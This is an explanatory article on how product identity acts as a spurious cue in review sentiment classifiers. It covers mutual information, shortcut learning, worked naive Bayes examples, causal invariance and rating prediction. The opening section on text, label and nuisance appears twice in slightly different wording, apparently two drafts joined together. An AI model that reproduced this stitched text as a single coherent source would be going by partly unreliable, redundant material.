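# Product identity as a nuisance in review sentiment classifiers: measuring generalisation under biased training data and on unseen products

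## How a product's identity can enter a sentiment classifier

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding from the wording of a text whether the writer's opinion is favourable or unfavourable. The texts are usually reviews of products, films and restaurants, because reviewers also give a star rating. Researchers convert the stars into two labels, positive and negative, and train a program, the classifier, to predict the label from the text alone. They differ in how they treat three-star reviews. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, counted one to three stars as negative and four or five as positive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, left three-star reviews out of their data from Amazon's Kindle shop.

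The standard procedure splits the labelled reviews at random into a training set, used to set the classifier's parameters, and a test set, held back until training ends. Accuracy is the share of test reviews that the classifier labels correctly. If half the reviews are positive, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Reviews mention the product as well as the reviewer's opinion of it, and some products are much better liked than others. A classifier can therefore achieve high accuracy by learning which products people like, so its accuracy alone does not establish that it responds to opinions. In an example from Bouvier and colleagues, someone may want a model that judges a review by its wording, without having learned from Amazon's customers that Star Wars films are good.

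### Text, label and nuisance

Bouvier and colleagues describe a review dataset with three variables, the text X, the label Y and a nuisance factor S. A nuisance factor is a recorded variable that the analyst has decided should not influence the prediction. In their study, S was the product ID, the code that identifies the item under review. The classifier never receives S as an input, but X contains information about the product, because reviews of a camera mention its lens mount and reviews of a novel mention its characters.

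For S to distort the predictions, two links have to be in place. The text must reveal the product, and the product must predict the label. Mutual information puts a number on each. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and for label and product it is

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

where H(Y), the entropy, is the average of −log P(Y), and H(Y | S) is the same average once the product is known. Suppose a collection holds equally many reviews of two films, one with 90% positive reviews and the other with 90% negative. Without the title, the label is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty if the logarithm has base 2. The title brings that down to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if both films had evenly divided reviews, and a full bit if all reviews of one were positive and all reviews of the other negative.

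The link between text and product is harder to measure, since almost no two reviews have the same text. Bouvier and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the product from the review and used how well it did to derive an approximate lower bound on the strength of the link. For the 50 most-reviewed products in each of four datasets, their 2019 estimates were 1.22 for Amazon books, 1.68 for local businesses on Yelp, 2.20 for Amazon music and 2.62 for Amazon electronics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the maximum for 50 products is ln 50, or about 3.9. The wording of a review therefore reveals a lot about which product it describes for electronics, and less for books.

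### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between label and nuisance that holds in the training data but need not hold where the classifier is later used. In Wang and Culotta's example from film reviews, "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive reviews because Steven Spielberg's films tend to be well received, while "wonderful" does so because it expresses approval. A classifier that works from word counts cannot separate these two reasons. In the classifier they trained, "seagal", from the name of the actor Steven Seagal, counted more heavily towards a negative label than "failure" did.

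Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject this contrast in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even for "amazing", because negation or sarcasm can reverse any word and a competent reader would never decide on one word alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that "the pizza was amazing" contains two different correlations. Some reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein writes that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the actors in it. Good actors may go with good reviews, but swapping one name for another should not change the sentiment. Correlations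 alone cannot show which words sentiment should be invariant to, so someone who knows the subject has to decide. Naming product ID as S is such a decision. For product names, Eisenstein's distinction is more useful than treating every single-word correlation as spurious.

A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples resembles the product problem. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The hospital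 corresponds to the product, and its pneumonia rate to the product's popularity.

Words other than product names can also be a nuisance. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes restaurant reviews selected so that all of the positive ones and none of the negative ones mentioned the ambiance. A language model trained on these reviews learned to predict "positive" whenever the word "ambiance" appeared.

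## How a product's identity can enter a sentiment classifier

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding, from the wording of a text, whether the writer's opinion is favourable or unfavourable. The texts are usually reviews of products, films and restaurants, because reviewers also give a star rating. Researchers turn the stars into two labels, positive and negative, and train a program, the classifier, to predict the label from the text alone. Studies differ in how they treat three-star reviews. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis*, counted one to three stars as negative and four or five as positive. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, left three-star reviews out of the data they took from Amazon's Kindle shop.

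The standard procedure splits the labelled reviews at random into a training set, used to train the classifier, and a test set, held back until training has finished. Accuracy is the share of test reviews that the classifier labels correctly. If half the test reviews are positive, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

Reviews mention the product they are about, and some products are much better liked than others. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy by learning which products people like rather than by responding to opinions. Bouvier and colleagues give the example of someone who might want a model to judge a review's wording without having learned from Amazon's customers that Star Wars films are good.

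### Text, label and nuisance

A review dataset of this kind has three variables: the text X, the label Y and a nuisance factor S. A nuisance factor is a recorded variable that the analyst has decided should not influence the prediction. For Bouvier and colleagues, S was the product ID, the code that identifies the item under review. The classifier never receives S as an input, but product identity still enters through X because reviews mention details specific to the product. Reviews of a camera mention its lens mount, for example, and reviews of a novel mention its characters.

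For S to distort the predictions, two links have to be in place. The text must reveal the product, and the product must predict the label. Mutual information puts a number on each. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and for label and product it is

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

where H(Y), the entropy, is the average of −log P(Y), and H(Y | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the product. Suppose a collection holds equally many reviews of two films, one with 90% positive reviews and the other with 90% negative. Without the title, the label is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty if the logarithm has base 2. The title brings that down to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if both films had evenly divided reviews, and a full bit if all reviews of one were positive and all reviews of the other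 negative.

The link between text and product is harder to measure, since almost no two reviews have the same text. Bouvier and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the product from the review and used its performance to derive an approximate lower bound on the strength of the link. For the 50 most-reviewed products in each of four datasets, their 2019 estimates were 1.22 for Amazon books, 1.68 for the review site Yelp, 2.20 for Amazon music and 2.62 for Amazon electronics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the maximum for 50 products is ln 50, or about 3.9. The text of an electronics review therefore contains much of the information needed to identify the product, while book reviews contain less.

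### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between label and nuisance that holds in the training data but may not hold where the classifier is later used. Wang and Culotta contrast "Spielberg", which appears mostly in positive film reviews because Steven Spielberg's films tend to be well received, with "wonderful", which appears there because it expresses approval. A classifier based on word counts cannot distinguish these reasons. In the classifier they trained, "seagal", from the name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, counted more heavily towards a negative label than "failure" did.

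Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject this contrast in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even for "amazing", because negation or sarcasm can reverse any word's meaning and a competent reader would never decide on one word alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that "the pizza was amazing" contains two different correlations. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Similarly, the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the actors in it. Some actors may appear more often in good reviews, but swapping one name for another should not change the sentiment.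 Correlations alone cannot show which words have this property, so someone who knows the subject has to decide. Naming product ID as S is such a decision, and Eisenstein's view is the more useful one for product names.

A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts more generally, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one of their examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The hospital corresponds to the product in a sentiment classifier, and the local rate of pneumonia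 corresponds to the product's popularity.

The nuisance can be something other than a name. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a language model trained on restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did. The model learned to predict "positive" when the word "ambiance" appeared.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier relies on it as a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) identified word patterns strongly associated with one label in two sets of film reviews. They then rewrote reviews to remove the pattern but keep the opinion, and checked whether the prediction of BERT, a 2018 language model, changed. None of the 13 patterns they could test made a significant difference. However, those patterns were sentiment words and the experiment used a single training run, so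 it does not show whether product names would affect predictions.

### How fastText weighs words

Bouvier and colleagues tested fastText, a classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues developed at Facebook and described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It was attractive because it was fast. In 2016, one pass through a large set of Amazon reviews took ten seconds, compared with hours or days for neural networks. Its accuracy was 94.6% on those reviews and 95.7% on Yelp reviews.

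It works in four steps:

1. Each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, has a vector, which is a list of numbers (20 of them in the 2019 study).
2. The program averages the vectors of all the words and pairs in the review.
3. A linear layer, which is a table of multipliers, turns the average into one score per label.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

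Word order counts only through the pairs, so that "not good" can have a different effect from "not" and "good" apart.

With two sentiment labels, fastText is equivalent to a list of positive or negative word weights, and the sign of their average across a review determines the predicted label. Zolotov and Kung (2017) point out in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* that multiplying an average of vectors by a table gives the same result as multiplying each vector first and then averaging. Each word can therefore have its own two scores, without the middle layer. Softmax depends only on the difference between these scores, so one number per word is enough.

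Training sets the weights by minimising a loss, the average of −log P(correct label) over the training reviews. The formula contains the texts and the labels and nothing else. No term in it marks "dull" as an opinion and "Skywalker" as a character. In the one-number version, each training step changes a word's weight in proportion to the sum, over the reviews that contain the word, of

(label − predicted probability of positive) × (the word's share of the review)

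where the label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Any word that occurs more often in positive than in negative reviews begins by gaining weight, whatever the cause. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, make the same point about standard training in general: minimising one loss over pooled data exploits every correlation present in the pool.

### A worked example

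This example uses invented numbers. A training set holds 1,000 reviews of a Star Wars film, 900 of them positive, and 1,000 reviews of another film, 900 of them negative, so it has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews overall. "Skywalker" appears in 40% of both the positive and the negative Star Wars reviews, and nowhere else, so it occurs in 360 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. "Dull" is three times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones for both films, and appears in 375 negative reviews and 125 positive ones in total.

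Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that gets its weights by counting, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, sets out the usual formula, which counts occurrences of words and adds a small constant to each count. Without the constant, and with reviews of equal length that use a word at most once, the weight of a word comes down to

ln [ P(word | positive) / P(word | negative) ]

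and the classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review. For "Skywalker" the weight is ln (0.36 / 0.04) = ln 9, about +2.2. For "dull" it is ln (0.125 / 0.375) = ln ⅓, about −1.1. A negative review that contains both, and is otherwise neutral, gets +1.1. The classifier calls it positive, with a probability of 75%. Two words as strong as "dull" would only produce a tie with the name, and it takes three to outweigh it.

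If the Star Wars film and the other film each have 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, "Skywalker" appears in 200 positive and 200 negative reviews, so its weight is ln 1 = 0. The classifier now labels the same review correctly.

| Star Wars reviews in training | "Skywalker" in positive / negative reviews | Weight of "Skywalker" | Weight of "dull" | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
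| 90% positive | 360 / 40 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +1.1 | positive |
| 50% positive | 200 / 200 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | negative |

FastText would arrive at different values because it adjusts all weights together, but it starts in the same direction. Before training, the predicted probability is 0.5 for every review. The first step moves the weight of "Skywalker" by an amount proportional to (360 − 40) × 0.5 = 160, and that of "dull" by a smaller amount, proportional to (125 − 375) × 0.5 = −125. The methods differ on names that occur together. If "Jedi" follows the same pattern as "Skywalker", naive Bayes gives each of them +2.2 and counts the film's popularity twice. In fastText, the adjustments shrink as the predictions improve, so the two names share the weight between them.

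A model that processes words in context can still learn to rely on a name. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on film reviews into which they had inserted one actor's name in positive reviews only and another's in negative reviews only. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the text named the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative ones fell from 70% to 33% when it named the "positive" actor. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every misleading review, meaning one whose inserted name was associated with the opposite label. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another, responded to the name and shifted the output towards a label before the model had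 processed the whole review. Each name in these runs appeared with only one label, which is rarely true of real products. In a further run with rarer names, an actor whose reviews were 80% of one label still lowered accuracy on misleading reviews by about four points.

### Why a random split hides the error

A random split gives the test set the same make-up as the training set, apart from chance differences. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Geirhos and colleagues observe that tests on i.i.d. data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule when both fit the data.

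In the Star Wars example, a classifier that uses the name as a shortcut scores higher on the test than one that gives the name no weight. In a test set of 400 reviews with the same proportions as the biased training set, "Skywalker" appears in 72 positive and 8 negative reviews, so labelling every review with the name positive is right 90% of the time. Twelve of these 80 reviews also contain "dull", and because the film is so popular, nine of the twelve are positive. The classifier with the shortcut labels all twelve positive and gets nine right, while the one without it labels them all negative and gets three right.

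The ranking reverses if the 200 Star Wars reviews in the test set are split evenly between positive and negative. Twenty reviews then contain both words, five positive and fifteen negative. The classifier with the shortcut labels five of them correctly, while the other labels fifteen correctly. Revealing this difference requires a test set deliberately built to break the link between product and label.

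Wang and Culotta found this trade-off in real reviews. They separated sentences in which a spurious word agreed with the label from those in which it conflicted, then removed spurious words from the classifier step by step. On film reviews, AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by about 20% on the agreeing sentences and rose by up to 20% on the conflicting ones. Most sentences were in the agreeing group, so the combined AUC fell as the classifier relied less on names.

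Newer models can also rely on such cues without this showing in their ordinary test accuracy. In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier on top of DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, using film reviews. Of these, 5% contained the name Morgan Freeman (mostly in positive reviews) or Adam Sandler (mostly in negative ones). Accuracy was 75.5% on held-out data like the training data and 75.9% on unaltered reviews. It was 87.0% when reviews contained a name that agreed with the label, but 57.4% when the name contradicted it. The classifier was a single linear layer over fixed text representations, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a fully trained model.

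Verma reports a starker case from fake-news detection, where the nuisance is the publisher. In a popular dataset, the genuine articles all come from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. A fully trained DistilBERT had an F1 score of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the topics in its training data. (F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of articles flagged as fake that really are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged.) On articles from other topics, it scored 0.689 after a correction for the different proportion of fake articles, a drop that testing only on the training topics would not have revealed.

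Collecting more reviews from the same source does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collection process in which a fraction r of the negative examples containing some word drops out, and show that the share of positives among the remaining examples with that word tends to 1 / (2 − r). If eight in nine negative "Skywalker" reviews went missing, the share would be the 90% in the example. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that 90%, and the test set has the same bias because it comes from the same process.

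### Two ways for the data to change

After training, the link between a product and its label can change, or the products can be new. Bouvier and colleagues test these cases separately. They call the first generalisation under target bias. In this case, the products and the way people word a good or bad review of each stay the same, and only the proportion of good and bad reviews per product differs between training and test. The Star Wars film whose later reviews turn negative is an example, and a heavy weight on "Skywalker" directly harms predictions there.

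In the second test, generalisation onto unknown, the test reviews concern products absent from training, and positive and negative reviews are equally common for every product in both sets. "Skywalker" therefore never appears in the test reviews. This test measures whether the opinion words learned from one group of products still work on another. For example, "unpredictable" may be praise for a thriller and a complaint about a toaster. A classifier can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. In practice, the two changes can also occur together. Wang and Culotta imagine a new and bad film by Spielberg, where the film is unknown to the classifier but its reviews contain a name that the classifier learned to weight from reviews of older films.

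## Deciding whether product identity should count as a nuisance

Before measuring how far a classifier relies on product identity, an analyst has to decide whether relying on it would be a mistake. That depends on whether the link between product and label will still hold where people use the classifier and, if it will, whether the prediction should use it. A shop that classifies next month's reviews of the same films can expect a popular film to stay popular, but may still want each label to reflect what that reviewer wrote rather than what most people think of the film.

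Bayes' rule separates two things that a product's identity can contribute. For a review with text X of product S,

odds of positive given X and S = [P(positive | S) / P(negative | S)] × [P(X | positive, S) / P(X | negative, S)]

The left-hand bracket is the product's popularity, which is the same for all its reviews. The right-hand bracket is the evidence from the wording, given how people write about that product. For the Star Wars film in the earlier example, popularity contributes odds of 9 to 1, so a review whose wording is three times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones still comes out positive, at 3 to 1. An analyst may want to exclude popularity but keep the wording evidence, and may even want to interpret that evidence in light of the product.

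### Which causes which

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a causal account of the problem. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to a nuisance if changing the nuisance, with all else as it was, would never change the prediction:

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for any two values s and s′

Here X(s) is the text as it would have been if the product were s. They divide the text into parts by their causal relations. For product ID, one part does not depend on the product ("I want my money back"), another depends on the product but has no causal connection to the label (a character's name), and a third is connected to both ("the lens fogs up"). The analyst need not sort the words into these parts, since the argument relies only on the causal relations between the parts.

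Those relations depend on the label:

- Helpfulness votes: product → text → label. Readers see the review and then vote, so the text causes the label.
- Star ratings: label → text ← product. The reviewer has an opinion and writes the text to explain it, so the label causes the text.

In both cases the product and the label may also have an association that does not run through the text.

The causal direction affects how an invariant classifier's predictions relate to the product. For star ratings, Veitch and colleagues prove that the predictions are independent of the product given the true label, so among truly positive reviews they have the same distribution for every product, and likewise among truly negative ones. For helpfulness votes, if a common cause links product and label, the predictions must be independent of the product without conditioning on the label.

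Enforcing the wrong condition can make a classifier mislabel many reviews. Suppose two films have the same number of reviews, but 90% are positive for one and 10% for the other. A perfect sentiment classifier meets the condition for star ratings, yet it labels 90% of the first film's reviews positive and 10% of the second's. Forcing those two rates to be equal would mislabel at least 40% of the reviews. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for predictions to be unaffected by the product, so a classifier can satisfy the right one and still change its prediction when the product changes. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to meet each condition, and the condition that matched the causal direction worked better.

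The causal direction for star ratings is less certain than the diagram suggests. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, note that some reviewers may list good and bad points first and then base the rating on them. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in a review. They inferred that the text had caused the rating if the star rating was closer to the average over all sentences, and that the rating came first if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

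This is weak evidence about any single review, because Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers, and their method assigns every review to whichever pattern fits better, even if neither fits well. It is still a reason not to base a decision about product identity on the causal direction alone.

### Common causes and selection

The association between product and label that does not run through the text can arise in two ways. One is confounding, where a common cause influences both. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and that fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do. This can also happen with a single product. If mostly enthusiasts buy a camera, its reviews will be favourable until a discount brings in other buyers.

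These diagrams have no separate arrow for product quality, the most obvious reason why some products get better reviews. An analyst can treat the maker's decisions as the common cause, because they determine both what reviewers have to describe and how much they like it. "Changing the product" therefore needs a clear definition. Someone who had bought a better camera would have been happier and written a more positive review, and a sentiment classifier should respond to that. It should ignore a change from one product to another when the reviewer's opinion stays the same.

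The other way is selection, where a review's inclusion in the dataset depends on both the label and the nuisance. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will be correlated with rating in the dataset even if it is not in the full collection.

Suppose a site lists 100 romantic comedies and 100 horror films. In each genre, half the films are good and have 80% positive reviews, and half are poor and have 20%. All the romantic comedies and all 50 good horror films pass the threshold, but only five of the poor horror films do. If the dataset takes the same number of reviews from each film that passes, 50% of the romantic comedy reviews are positive, compared with about 75% of the horror reviews.

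The filter keeps or drops whole films, so it does not change any film's own share of positive reviews, but it does link the positive label to every word that horror films have in common. A classifier trained on this dataset may treat "haunted" as a sign of praise and then misclassify reviews of the poor, little-reviewed horror films that the filter removed. A filter on individual reviews, such as one that keeps only long reviews or only those with many helpful votes, can also change the share of positive reviews for a single product.

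The distinction affects how an analyst can judge whether the link will last. A dataset's documentation usually describes its filters, and the analyst may be able to go back to the unfiltered reviews. A common cause leaves no such record, so the analyst has to know something about the buyers. Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for star ratings that covers both cases. If only the association that bypasses the text changes, and the overall share of each label stays the same, the invariant classifier that did best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on the new data.

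Grunenwald and colleagues describe another mechanism, in which the label itself produces the misleading feature. For instance, unhappy customers might quote the model number more often because they are asking for a refund. The researchers used each mechanism to plant an artificial cue in Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, then reversed the cue's link with the label at test time. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 12% with the label-generated cue, from 87% to 50% with confounding and from 84% to 54% with selection. The cues differed in strength, so these figures cannot be used to rank the mechanisms, but any of the three can produce a damaging shortcut.

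### Purely spurious associations

Veitch and colleagues do not treat every association between nuisance and label as an error. Whether a dependence is spurious is, in their words, "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst". They do define one clear case. The association is purely spurious if

Y is independent of X, given S and the part of X that S does not affect

Once a reader knows the product and has read the part of the text that does not depend on it, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

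"Skywalker" in the earlier example fits this definition. It was equally common in the film's positive and negative reviews, so within those reviews it gives no information about the reviewer's opinion. All its weight in the trained classifier came from the contrast with the other film. A quick way to check whether a word fits is to compare its frequency in positive and negative reviews of the same product. "Fogs up" would not fit, because it is more common in a lens's negative reviews than in its positive ones.

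Veitch and colleagues prove that when the association between product and sentiment is purely spurious, the best invariant classifier is also the one with the smallest worst-case loss over all the datasets that a change in the association could produce. The proof requires every product to have both positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't cover data in which a product has only positive ones. When the association is not purely spurious, an invariant classifier discards words that depend on both product and opinion, even if they would help everywhere.

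The theory also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the product is statistically independent of the product. This assumption can easily fail for real reviews. For example, photographers may write more technically than novel readers, whatever they are reviewing. Enforcing invariance to product identity would then remove more information than it should.

### Words whose meaning depends on the product

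"Cheap" is praise for a basic toaster and often a complaint about a watch. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) describes similar cases. A widely used list of sentiment words marks "crush" as negative, but a blender that crushes ice is working well. "Cold" is generally negative but positive for a fridge. A classifier that ignores the product cannot get such words right unless other words in the review reveal what the product is.

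In this invented example, a dataset has 1,000 toaster reviews and 1,000 watch reviews, each set split evenly between positive and negative, so neither product is better liked. The word "cheap" appears in 150 positive and 50 negative toaster reviews, and in 50 positive and 150 negative watch reviews.

| Reviews with "cheap" | Positive | Negative | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 150 | 50 | positive | 75% |
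| Watch | 50 | 150 | negative | 75% |
| Both, product unknown | 200 | 200 | either | 50% |

The mutual information between product and label is zero here, but knowing the product still raises accuracy on these reviews from 50% to 75%. All of the gain comes from the wording term in Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the review's wording is under each label, given the product.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, make this argument in general form, and it is the best case against treating identity as a nuisance. They study data from several domains, meaning sources that each have their own distribution of texts and labels. Under posterior drift, the right label for the same text differs from one domain to another. They compare the lowest error rates that three kinds of classifier could achieve:

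R(text only) ≥ R(text and partial information about the domain) ≥ R(text and the domain itself)

The ordering holds because a classifier with an additional input can always ignore it. Zhu and colleagues use two quantities to show when the additional input helps. The margin γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given the domain information. The disagreement ε is the chance that two randomly drawn pieces of domain information make different labels most likely for the same text. Under posterior drift, ignoring the domain adds at least γε/2 to the error rate. For the reviews with "cheap", γ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and ε is also 0.5, so using the domain guarantees a gain of at least 12.5 percentage points, and the actual gain is 25 points.

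If one rule is best in every domain, the advantage disappears for a sufficiently flexible classifier. Zhu and colleagues argue that a single rule is typically best in image recognition, where a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch. They expect posterior drift to be common in language, because people read and rate the same sentence differently.

They tested the idea on Amazon reviews from the Amazon-WILDS dataset, treating each reviewer as a domain. The task was to predict a rating of one to five stars. The training set had 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set had 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. One model received only the review. The other also received 20 more reviews by the same person, without their ratings, as a sample of how that person writes. Average accuracy was 72.2% without the additional reviews and 73.4% with them. At the 10th percentile of reviewers,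 the level that nine in ten exceed, accuracy was 55.1% without them and 56.4% with them. The average gain of 1.2 points is only just larger than the uncertainty of ±1.1 reported for the model that received only the review. The 10th-percentile gain is 1.3 points, and each of the two accuracies behind it has an uncertainty of ±0.8.

The theorem is sound, but it does not settle whether product identity should count as a nuisance. It assumes that training and test domains come from the same population, so that domain information predicts the same things in both. A Star Wars film whose reviews turn negative violates that assumption. Posterior drift also covers changes in either bracket of Bayes' rule. The right label for an ambiguous review can differ between products because the words mean different things, or only because one product is more popular. Similarly, in the reviewer experiment, some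 people may use "good" more sparingly than others, and some may give more stars.

An analyst can keep the product information that helps a classifier interpret words such as "cheap". The category is often enough for this without the product ID, since "cold" means much the same for all fridges. Balancing positive and negative reviews within each product then removes popularity from the training data but keeps the product's effect on meaning.

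### Guessing a rating

A site may want the best guess of how many stars a reviewer gave, for example to fill in ratings missing from imported reviews. Popularity is then legitimate evidence, and a long line of sentiment models takes product identity as an input. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification*, justify this by observing that better products tend to get higher ratings. Their model learns a list of 200 numbers for every product and another for every user. It processes the review twice, once with the user's numbers and once with the product's, and each set determines which words and sentences count most. They also tested the inputs separately, on film reviews from IMDb with ten rating levels and Yelp reviews with five:

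| Input | IMDb | Yelp 2013 | Yelp 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| Text and product | 49.3% | 64.1% | 64.6% |
| Text and user | 52.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| Text, user and product | 55.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |

Product identity on its own added 0.3 points at most, probably partly because the text already reveals much of what the product ID would add. The balance between user and product information differed in *Dual Memory Network Model for Biased Product Review Classification* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which stored the two in separate components. The user component was 1.3 points more accurate than the product component on IMDb, but the product component was better on Yelp. They suggest this is because film reviews are more subjective.

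Later models also take in the text of earlier reviews. Lyu, Foster and Graham (2020), in *Improving Document-Level Sentiment Analysis with User and Product Context*, made a model memorise every earlier review of the same product and every earlier review by the same user. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Rich Textual User-Product Context for Improving Sentiment Analysis*, started from BERT. With the review text alone, its accuracy was 50.8% on IMDb and 67.2% on Yelp 2013. Adding user and product identity raised this to 55.4% and 69.1%. With the text of earlier reviews and links between similar users and products, it reached 59.7% and 70.7%. Lyu, Yang and colleagues did not separate the product's contribution from the user's, which may be the larger, judging by Wu and colleagues' figures.

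Recommendation systems depend on such information even more, because they predict a rating before the user has written anything about the item. The language model in *Reason4Rec* (2025) receives the item's average rating, other people's reviews of it, and the user's own history.

These accuracies don't show how the models would perform if a product's reputation changed. The models learn about a product from its earlier reviews, which raises their benchmark scores. This suits a site whose catalogue changes slowly, but it could make predictions worse on a site with many new or recently altered products.

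### A product that really is defective

Suppose a kettle has a faulty seal and 90% of its reviews are negative. The link between product and label reflects a real fault and will last as long as the fault does. If the aim is to estimate how likely the next buyer is to be unhappy, ignoring the link would be a mistake.

If the aim is to find out what each buyer wrote, the link between product and sentiment is still a nuisance. Suppose a buyer whose kettle works writes a mildly favourable review, in wording three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The kettle's odds of a positive review are 1 to 9, and the wording raises them only to 1 to 3, so a classifier that uses the kettle's popularity labels the review negative. Using popularity improves accuracy on average, because most people who write ambiguously about this kettle are unhappy. But the errors fall on the satisfied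 minority, and they continue after the manufacturer has replaced the seal, until someone retrains the classifier.

The word "leaks" should keep its weight in either case. If no other kettle leaks, the word may identify the kettle almost as well as the model number does, but it is also the complaint. Deleting every word that reveals the product would delete some of the opinions. This is a reason to define the nuisance as the product's popularity rather than as everything in the text specific to the product.

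### Comparing opinion between products

An analyst who wants to know which of two products people prefer can compare star ratings where they exist, but needs a classifier for forum posts and other texts without ratings. The analyst then compares the share of texts about each product that the classifier labels positive. If the classifier uses product identity as a shortcut for sentiment, it distorts the difference the analyst wants to measure.

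Even a classifier that treats all products alike distorts it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, explain that if the error rates are the same in two groups, the measured difference is on average

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × the real difference

If 80% of posts about product A and 60% of posts about product B are positive, the real gap is 20 points. A classifier that recognises 90% of positive posts and wrongly labels 20% of negative ones as positive will label 76% of A's posts and 62% of B's as positive, a gap of only 14 points.

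A shortcut can have the opposite effect and widen the gap between products. If the classifier has learned to associate A with positive sentiment, it may recognise 95% of A's positive posts but also label 40% of its negative ones positive. For the less popular B, the rates might be 80% and 10%. If 80% of A's posts and 60% of B's are actually positive, the classifier will label 84% and 52% positive, widening the gap from 20 points to 32. Overall accuracy may not reveal either error.

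Correcting the counts afterwards requires an assumption about what stays the same between products. According to *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), if the label causes the text, the distribution of classifier scores within each label is stable, so error rates measured on one dataset apply to another. If the text causes the label, the probability of a label given the text is stable instead. Words like "cheap" can violate both assumptions.

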